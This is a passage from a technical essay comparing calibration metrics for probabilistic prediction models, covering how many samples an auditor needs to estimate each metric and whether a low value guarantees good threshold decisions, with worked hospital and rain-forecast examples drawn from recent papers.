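An example from *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan et al.) shows why. Suppose a model predicts 0.4 for half the patients and 0.6 for the other half. The table gives two possible ground truths.

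| Patients | Share of all patients | Model's prediction | Ground truth 1 | Ground truth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 1/12 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kind B | 5/12 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Kind C | 1/12 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kind D | 5/12 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In both cases, half of the patients with each prediction return, so the pairs have the same distribution. Under ground truth 1, the only calibrated predictor is the constant 0.5, and dCE is 0.1. Under ground truth 2, changing the prediction to 0.5 for kinds A and C gives a calibrated predictor, so dCE is at most 0.017. If the predictions were 0.49 and 0.51, a similar construction would give distances of 0.01 and at most 0.0002.

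An auditor who could see the inputs would need only 35 records to distinguish the two cases in the table with 95% confidence. Under ground truth 2, every patient of kind A returns and no patient of kind C does. Under ground truth 1, a sample of 35 would contain an exception to this pattern more than 95% of the time.

Błasiok and colleagues define the *lower distance* and the *upper distance* as the smallest and largest values of dCE that are compatible with the distribution of pairs. The upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower distance. smCE is within a factor of two of the lower distance, so it is about as informative about dCE as any measure based on pairs can be.

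The pairs do determine the upper distance, which equals the dCE we would get by treating all patients with the same prediction as a single kind. The partition argument for dCE therefore applies, so the upper distance is 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth. But Gopalan and colleagues prove that estimating it better than quadratically takes a sample of order √d, where d is the number of different predictions.

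The proof modifies the example so that every patient has a slightly different prediction. In principle, an auditor could identify the patients of kinds A and C by their predictions and change only those. But the auditor can't tell from a single label whether a patient was certain to return or had an even chance, and so learns nothing useful until the same prediction appears twice. With a million different predictions, a repeat takes on the order of a thousand records.

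### More than two possible labels

The number of samples needed rises sharply if a model predicts a probability for each of many diagnoses a patient might receive. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, prove that distinguishing a perfectly calibrated model from one at a constant distance from calibration requires a number of samples exponential in the number of labels (here, diagnoses).

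The number of predictions that are all far from one another can grow exponentially with the number of labels. Patients with these predictions could receive their diagnoses in two ways. Each patient's diagnosis could be drawn separately from the predicted probabilities, or all patients with the same prediction could share one diagnosis, drawn in advance. As with the two hospitals, a sample without repeated predictions looks the same in both cases. Seeing a repeat takes about as many records as the square root of the number of predictions, which is still exponentially large.

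Extending smCE to functions of the whole list of probabilities gives a metric that is continuous in both the predictor and the ground truth but still requires an exponentially large sample. A function that changes slowly can take unrelated values at predictions that are far apart, and there can be exponentially many such predictions when the list is long.

*Projected smooth calibration*, which the same paper introduces, needs fewer samples because it considers only functions of weighted sums of the probabilities. If the error is low, the total predicted probability for any set of diagnoses, such as all heart conditions, is smoothly calibrated. An auditor can test whether the error is at most α with a sample whose size is polynomial in the number of labels, although the exponent grows in proportion to 1/α.

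### Many overlapping groups

For the continuized distance, an audit with many groups can require too many samples to be practical. Derhake and colleagues prove this with a population described by k − 1 yes-or-no attributes, such as having diabetes or having had a stroke, in which every combination is equally common. Each attribute defines a group, and patients with none of the attributes form one more. These k groups divide the population into 2^(k−1) cells, one for each combination of attributes.

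The model predicts 0.5 for everybody. In the random hospital, every patient has a true probability of 0.5, so the continuized distance is 0. In a settled hospital, patients in exactly half of the combinations always return and the rest never do. Only the ground truth is calibrated on every cell, and it differs from the model by 0.5 for every patient, so the continuized distance is 0.5.

If the auditor knew which combinations would always return in the settled hospital, five records would be enough to distinguish it from the random one, whose labels would match that pattern on all five records only once in 32 times. But the settled hospital could have any of an enormous number of patterns, so Derhake and colleagues compare the random hospital with a settled one chosen at random. They show that the total variation distance between samples of m records from the two hospitals is at most of order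 m²/2^k, so the auditor needs on the order of 2^(k/2) records.

For 20 groups, the minimum is about 1,000 records, which is feasible to collect. About 2,500 would distinguish these particular hospitals with 95% confidence, because a random hospital's repeated combinations would almost certainly include a pair with different labels. For 60 groups, the minimum is about a billion records, which is more than the number of patients at any hospital. A detailed medical record can easily contain 60 yes-or-no attributes.

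The table summarizes the bounds for two possible labels, ignoring constants.

| Metric | Sufficient sample | Necessary sample in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| smCE | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| dCE | \|X\|/ε² | √\|X\|/ε |
| Upper distance, with d different predictions | d/ε² | √d, for better than a quadratic approximation |
| Continuized distance, with k groups | \|X\|/ε² | 2^(k/2) |

### A guarantee when there are few cells

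Derhake and colleagues also give a positive result. Suppose the groups create ℓ cells, the smallest of which has a share γ of the population, and let ε be at most γ. The auditor needs to see only each patient's prediction, label and cell. From a sample of order

ℓ⁴ · log(ℓ/δ) / (ε²γ),

the auditor can compute an estimate θ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

θ − ε ≤ continuized distance ≤ 4√(ℓθ) + √ε.

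This result gives upper and lower bounds on the distance but doesn't measure it to a chosen accuracy. The bounds are far apart because the auditor doesn't use the inputs within a cell, so the quadratic barrier for prediction-only access applies there. Qiao's lower bound would apply to an auditor who did use those inputs, since the continuized distance is dCE when the only group is the whole population.

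Derhake and colleagues describe the sample bound as loose, and it is possible to improve it considerably. For 100 equally common cells and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 10¹⁴ records before the logarithm and constants. Instead, let θ be the average of smCE over the cells, weighted by their shares. The sampling error of this average is of order √(ℓ/m), as for binned ECE with ℓ bins, so a sample of order ℓ/ε² is enough. That is about a million records in the example, again ignoring constants. Applying the bounds on smCE within each cell and averaging them gives

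θ/2 ≤ continuized distance ≤ √(32θ).

The factor ℓ disappears from the upper bound because the average of several numbers' square roots is never larger than the square root of the numbers' average. Even so, to clear a model by showing that the distance is at most 0.05, the auditor has to establish that θ is below 0.00008, which takes on the order of 160 million times ℓ samples.

### Making the audit affordable

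The simplest remedy is to use few groups and few predictions. Five yes-or-no attributes create at most 32 cells, while ten can create 1,024. If the hospital also rounds its predictions to the nearest 10%, each of the 32 cells has at most 11 distinct predictions, for a total of 352 combinations of cell and prediction. The auditor can then measure ECE within each cell and take the weighted average, which is never below the continuized distance. About 140,000 records keep the expected error of this average below 0.05. The audit can still work when some cells are rare, because cells that together hold 1% of the population can add at most 0.01 to the distance, though the auditor would learn almost nothing about the patients in those cells.

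Derhake and colleagues suggest restricting the possible ground truths, for example to a class with a low *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In the hard example, the settled hospital's outcomes can follow any pattern that divides the combinations in half. Suppose instead that a patient returns exactly when a weighted sum of 59 attributes exceeds a threshold. The VC dimension is then 60. By standard results in learning theory, the auditor can learn the ground truth to within 0.05 from a sample of order 60/0.05, or 1,200, up to a logarithmic factor. If the auditor also knows the marginal, the Lipschitz bound gives the continuized distance to within 0.05.

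However, the sample may not reveal whether the restriction is true. If an auditor assumes that risk varies in a simple way, a constant probability of 0.5 would fit the random hospital well. Until combinations of attributes repeated, it would fit most settled hospitals equally well, and the auditor would report a distance near 0 for them when the true distance was 0.5. The assumption therefore needs support from outside the sample, such as medical knowledge about how the attributes affect risk.

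An auditor could estimate directly how random the labels are by collecting several independent labels for each input. Derhake and colleagues mention this option, with the example of asking several doctors whether an X-ray shows a broken bone. Two labels for the same patient always agree in the settled hospital but disagree half the time in the random hospital. Five patients with two labels each are therefore enough to distinguish the hospitals with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of groups.

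Two labels also help in general. If y1 and y2 are independent labels for the same input, the expected value of

(f − y1)(f − y2)

is (f − p*)². Averaging this product over patients estimates the mean squared distance between the model and the ground truth, which the Brier score can't separate from the randomness of the labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,153 patients with two labels each are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Its square root is at least the ℓ1 distance to the ground truth, and therefore at least dCE, the distance to multicalibration and the continuized distance. A low value clears the model on all three metrics, though a high value doesn't convict it, since a calibrated model can be far from the ground truth.

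Showing that these distances are small still takes a fairly large sample. To get a bound near 0.05, the auditor has to estimate the mean squared distance to within about 0.0025. If the model is exactly right and every label is a fair coin toss, this takes about 38,000 patients with two labels each.

For many predictions, a second label doesn't exist. Whether a patient returns to hospital within a month is observed only once. Second opinions on an X-ray are easier to get, but doctors with similar training may make the same mistakes, so their labels may not be independent. If the labels are positively correlated, the average product is higher, and the auditor would tend to overestimate the model's distance from the ground truth.

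## Does continuity make a metric less useful for decisions?

Continuity in the predictor can make a metric less useful for decisions, but continuity in the ground truth does not. A hospital that acts when a prediction reaches 0.75 will act on a patient at 0.7501 but not on one at 0.7499. A metric that is continuous in the predictor hardly changes when a model's predictions move from 0.7499 to 0.7501, even if every decision changes.

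Rossellini and colleagues call a metric *testable* if a finite sample can estimate it reliably, and *actionable* if a low value guarantees good decisions. They describe expected calibration error (ECE) as actionable but not testable, and distance to calibration (dCE) as testable but not actionable. The latter description fits smooth calibration error (smCE) better, because dCE is not fully testable when the number of inputs is unlimited.

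### Acting on a threshold

Suppose the hospital offers a follow-up visit to every patient whose prediction is at least τ. In the loss that Rossellini and colleagues use, an unnecessary visit adds τ and a missed patient adds 1 − τ. Under this loss, a hospital that knew each patient's true probability p* would offer a visit exactly when p* is at least τ.

Now suppose a quarter of patients never return and the rest always do. A model that predicts 0.75 for everybody is perfectly calibrated. We adjust it to predict 0.75 + ε for the patients who never return and 0.75 − ε for the others, so its dCE is at most ε. With a threshold of 0.75, the hospital visits everyone who doesn't need it and nobody who does. Its average loss is

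0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 3/8.

Visiting only the patients below 0.75 would have given a loss of zero. The hospital's *regret*, which is its loss minus the lowest loss that any rule could achieve with the same predictions, is therefore 3/8, however small ε is. The model's ECE is 3/8 + ε, and Rossellini and colleagues prove that regret is at most ECE at every threshold.

They found the same pattern in 100 simulations. In each one, they fitted a logistic regression to 500 points from a curve that the model could not always match, then made decisions at a threshold of 0.35. Low ECE went with low regret, but the relationship between dCE and regret was noisy and sometimes negligible.

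Regret jumps when the predictor changes, but not when the ground truth does. The hospital's rule and any other rule based on the same predictions differ in loss only for patients who get a visit under one rule but not the other. For each of these patients, the difference in expected loss is τ − p* or p* − τ, which changes by exactly as much as p* does. The difference in average loss between the two rules is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth. Regret is the largest such difference, so it is 1-Lipschitz too.

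### Why the conflict is unavoidable

*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) proves that no calibration measure can be complete, continuous in the predictions and decision-theoretic. The result applies to a forecaster who makes T predictions in sequence, with errors added up over time. A measure is *complete* if perfectly calibrated forecasts get a total error that grows more slowly than T. It is *decision-theoretic* if it is at least a constant times the regret of anyone who trusts the forecasts, compared with someone who relies on the best single forecast used throughout.

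For the proof, suppose it rains on half of T days, and the forecast is 1/2 − ε on rainy days and 1/2 + ε on dry ones. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 1/2 is wrong every day. Always taking one would have been right on half the days, so the regret is T/2 wrong decisions. A decision-theoretic measure therefore has to grow in proportion to T. If we change every forecast to 1/2, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and a complete measure has to grow more slowly than T. Since ε can be as small as we like, a measure with both properties is discontinuous in the forecasts.

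The weather is the same in both cases and only the forecasts change, so the theorem is not an argument against continuity in the ground truth. ECE is complete, decision-theoretic and 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth p*.

### Rewards for misreporting

A metric is *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimizes the expected error by reporting them. Qiao and Zhao show that the same jump can let a forecaster get a lower expected error by misreporting. In their construction, the true probability of rain starts at 1/2, rises slightly after each rainy day and falls slightly after each dry one. Each step is half the size of the one before, so later steps can't undo an earlier one. The probability on every rainy day is therefore below the final value, and the probability on every dry day is above it.

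If the forecaster is honest, someone whose threshold equals that final value is wrong every day, and over 10,000 days their regret is at least 5,000 wrong decisions. If the forecaster instead says 1/2 every day, regret comes only from the imbalance between rainy and dry days, which averages about 80. Qiao and Zhao prove that in a world like this, every complete, decision-theoretic measure gives the honest forecaster an error proportional to T and gives constant forecasts of 1/2 a much smaller one.

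The construction requires true probabilities that depend extremely precisely on past weather. If each probability also includes random noise of size c, the conflict largely disappears. Qiao and Zhao propose a measure based on the largest total error among forecasts at or below any cutoff, averaged over random subsets of the days. This measure is decision-theoretic, and with the noise it is truthful up to a factor of order √log(1/c) and a small additive term.

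Continuity in the predictor does not guarantee truthfulness either. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing every prediction with the average prediction never raises smCE or dCE on a sample, and often lowers it. A forecaster can therefore look better calibrated by ignoring the differences between cases.

Their alternative divides the predictions at a random cutoff, adds up the prediction errors on each side, and squares the two totals. The metric is the average over all cutoffs, divided by the square of the number of records. If the outcomes are independent and the forecaster makes all the predictions at once, the expected metric is the sum of two parts. The first is the value the metric would have with the true probabilities in place of the labels, and the second is a variance that the predictions can't affect. The first part is zero if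 the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

This metric is Lipschitz in the predictions, and an auditor can estimate it to within ε from a sample of order 1/ε². But it is not decision-theoretic. In the umbrella example, a random cutoff falls between the two forecasts with probability 2ε, and otherwise the errors cancel, so the metric is about ε/4 even though the forecasts mislead the user every day.

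*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no metric for forecasts made one at a time can be exactly truthful, complete and sound, whether or not it is continuous. Suppose the chance of rain is 1/2 for n days and then 1 for another n days. In the rare case where the first n days are all dry, an honest forecaster looks badly miscalibrated, while one who says 1/2 every day looks perfectly calibrated. However, the advantage from lying can be tiny. The paper also constructs complete and sound metrics under which honesty is optimal up to a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of days grows.

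### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues propose a metric that is both testable and actionable for ordinary threshold rules. *Cutoff calibration error* is the largest total prediction error over any interval I of predictions,

Cutoff(f, p*) = max over intervals I of |E[(y − f(x)) · 1(f(x) in I)]|.

On a sample, this is the same as the Kuiper statistic that Guy and colleagues computed for Californian households.

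To see how the metric limits regret, suppose the hospital could do better by lowering its threshold from τ to c. This changes decisions only for patients with predictions between c and τ, and the gain is their average y − τ multiplied by their share of all patients. Because their predictions are below τ, replacing τ with f(x) can only increase this quantity, and the result is at most the cutoff error. The same argument works for raising the threshold. Rossellini and colleagues prove a bound of twice the cutoff error for every monotone rule, including rules that visit only patients with low predictions.

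In the example with predictions near 0.75, the cutoff error is 3/16 + 3ε/4. Lowering the threshold to visit everyone would reduce the loss by 3/16, and reversing the rule would reduce it by 3/8, so both bounds are nearly exact.

The argument also covers non-monotone rules. Rossellini and colleagues defend excluding these rules by noting that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. A rule that acts on r separate intervals of predictions differs from a threshold rule on at most r + 1 intervals, so its advantage is at most r + 1 times the cutoff error. The umbrella rule acts on one interval, so its advantage is at most twice the cutoff error.

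Cutoff error jumps when the predictor changes. In the example, it goes from 0 for the constant model to above 3/16 for the adjusted one. But it is still 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth, as all weighted calibration errors are. Its weight b is either 1 or −1 throughout one interval and 0 elsewhere.

It is also auditable, however many different inputs or predictions there are. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the estimate from n records is within

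(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For accuracy 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives about 202,000 records, but the constant is very cautious. For a perfectly calibrated model with predictions near 0.5, 10,000 records give an estimate of about 0.008 on average, while the bound allows an error of 0.22.

An auditor doesn't need a metric to be continuous in the predictor, because only the ground truth is uncertain. Binned ECE, for example, is auditable even though it is discontinuous in the predictor. Cutoff error is also auditable and, unlike binned ECE, doesn't depend on a choice of bins.

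A low cutoff error is a weak guarantee for small groups of patients. If the cutoff error is 0.01 and only 2% of patients have predictions above the threshold, those predictions could still be off by 0.5 on average.

The guarantee also weakens as the alternative rules become more complicated. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that the sample needed to estimate regret against a family of corrections to the predictions depends on the VC dimension of the threshold rules that the corrections produce. This dimension is small for monotone corrections but infinite for smooth (1-Lipschitz) ones, which can cross the threshold any number of times by tiny amounts, so no finite sample is enough to estimate regret against all smooth corrections.

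### Changing how people use predictions

Qiao and Zhao's theorem assumes that people treat each prediction as exact. Two 2026 papers avoid it by changing this assumption.

In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan and colleagues add random noise between −σ and σ to each prediction before the user acts. They prove that the user's regret, compared with any other rule applied to the noisy predictions, is at most of order

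σ + smCE/σ.

The best σ is about √smCE, which gives regret of order √smCE. The noise works because it makes the chance of acting rise gradually as the prediction crosses the threshold, instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

With ε = 0.0001 and σ = 0.01, the hospital in the first example would visit about half of each kind of patient. Its average loss would fall from 0.375 to 0.189, close to the 0.186 that the best rule for the noisy predictions would achieve. But noise can also destroy useful information. If the model had predicted 0.7501 for patients who return and 0.7499 for the others, the hospital's loss would have been 0 without noise and about 0.186 with it. The guarantee holds only because its benchmark also uses the noisy predictions.

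*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a related impossibility result, that no metric can both limit the regret of every user who treats predictions as exact and approach 0 on samples from a perfectly calibrated model. As with ECE, even a perfectly calibrated model scores badly on a sample without repeated predictions, in this case because some rule based on the predictions matches every label in hindsight.

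One solution is for users to round predictions before acting. *Soft-binned calibration decision loss* (SCDL) rounds each prediction at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. It then estimates the largest regret from acting on the rounded predictions, ignoring errors of up to 1/m that rounding could have caused. A finer grid reveals more miscalibration but leaves fewer records at each point. SCDL therefore takes the larger of the estimated regret and 1/m for each m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and returns the smallest result.

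If SCDL is at most α, users who round predictions to a grid with spacing between α/2 and α have a regret of at most 4α. This holds for any number of actions, provided utilities lie between 0 and 1. SCDL is continuous in the predictor f, with a Hölder exponent of 1/2. It is also 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth because, as with binned ECE, changing the ground truth while f is fixed changes only the average labels at the grid points.

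For a calibrated model, the average SCDL of a sample of T records is at most of order (log T)/√T. Binned ECE with a suitable number of bins gives a similar decision guarantee at a rate of 1/T^(1/3). Ignoring constants, SCDL's rate is better only above about 24 million records. But in the experiments by Bairaktari and colleagues, SCDL had the lowest estimation variance in most settings. It also tracked regret when the best correction was not monotone, while cutoff error did not.

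The criticism that cutoff error misses overconfidence is too harsh. Cutoff error does detect it, because pulling overconfident predictions towards the middle is a monotone correction.

SCDL's guarantee holds only if the hospital rounds predictions as prescribed. This rounding is random, so two patients with the same prediction may get different decisions. Rounding every prediction down to the grid would avoid this and, as Bairaktari and colleagues note, keep both the decision guarantee and the sampling rate. The metric would no longer be continuous in the predictor, but an auditor could still measure it.

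### Comparing neighbouring predictions

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, change the quantity that the auditor estimates instead of the user's behaviour. Their metric, *rankECE*, adapts the two-label estimate of squared error, using the patient with the next-highest prediction in place of a second label for the same patient. With n records sorted by prediction, it is the expected value of

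(1/n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ₊₁), for i from 1 to n − 1.

The target depends on n, so it can be estimated without assumptions about the true distribution. By Chatterjee and Barber's bound, about 3,700 records are enough for accuracy 0.05 with 95% confidence. The metric never exceeds the squared version of ECE, which averages the squared gap between prediction and true frequency. It is lower by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the gap rises and falls as the prediction increases. For n of at least 4, the metric is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated.

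Regret is at most ECE, which is at most the square root of its squared version. RankECE therefore limits regret to

√(rankECE + (V + 1)/n).

If higher predictions always go with higher true frequencies, V is at most 2. Without a limit on V, the auditor gets no useful guarantee about decisions. Because of the square root, the general bound also requires about 1.5 million records to show that regret is at most 0.05, even if the estimate is 0.

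RankECE is discontinuous in the predictor f. For example, half the labels might be 1, with all predictions within ε of 1/2. If the predictions are unrelated to the labels, the products of neighbouring errors average out and rankECE is about 0. If every patient with label 0 is just below 1/2 and every patient with label 1 is just above, nearly all neighbouring errors have the same sign and rankECE is about 1/4. But when f is fixed, each product changes by at most the sum of the changes in two patients' true frequencies, so rankECE is 2-Lipschitz in the ground truth.

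| Metric | Constant in p* | Continuous in the predictor | Auditable with unlimited inputs | Rules that the regret guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 1 | No | No | All |
| Cutoff error | 1 | No | Yes | Those that act on few intervals |
| smCE | 1 | Yes | Yes | All, if users add noise |
| SCDL | 1 | Yes | Yes | All, if users round |
| rankECE | 2 | No | Yes | All, if V is limited |
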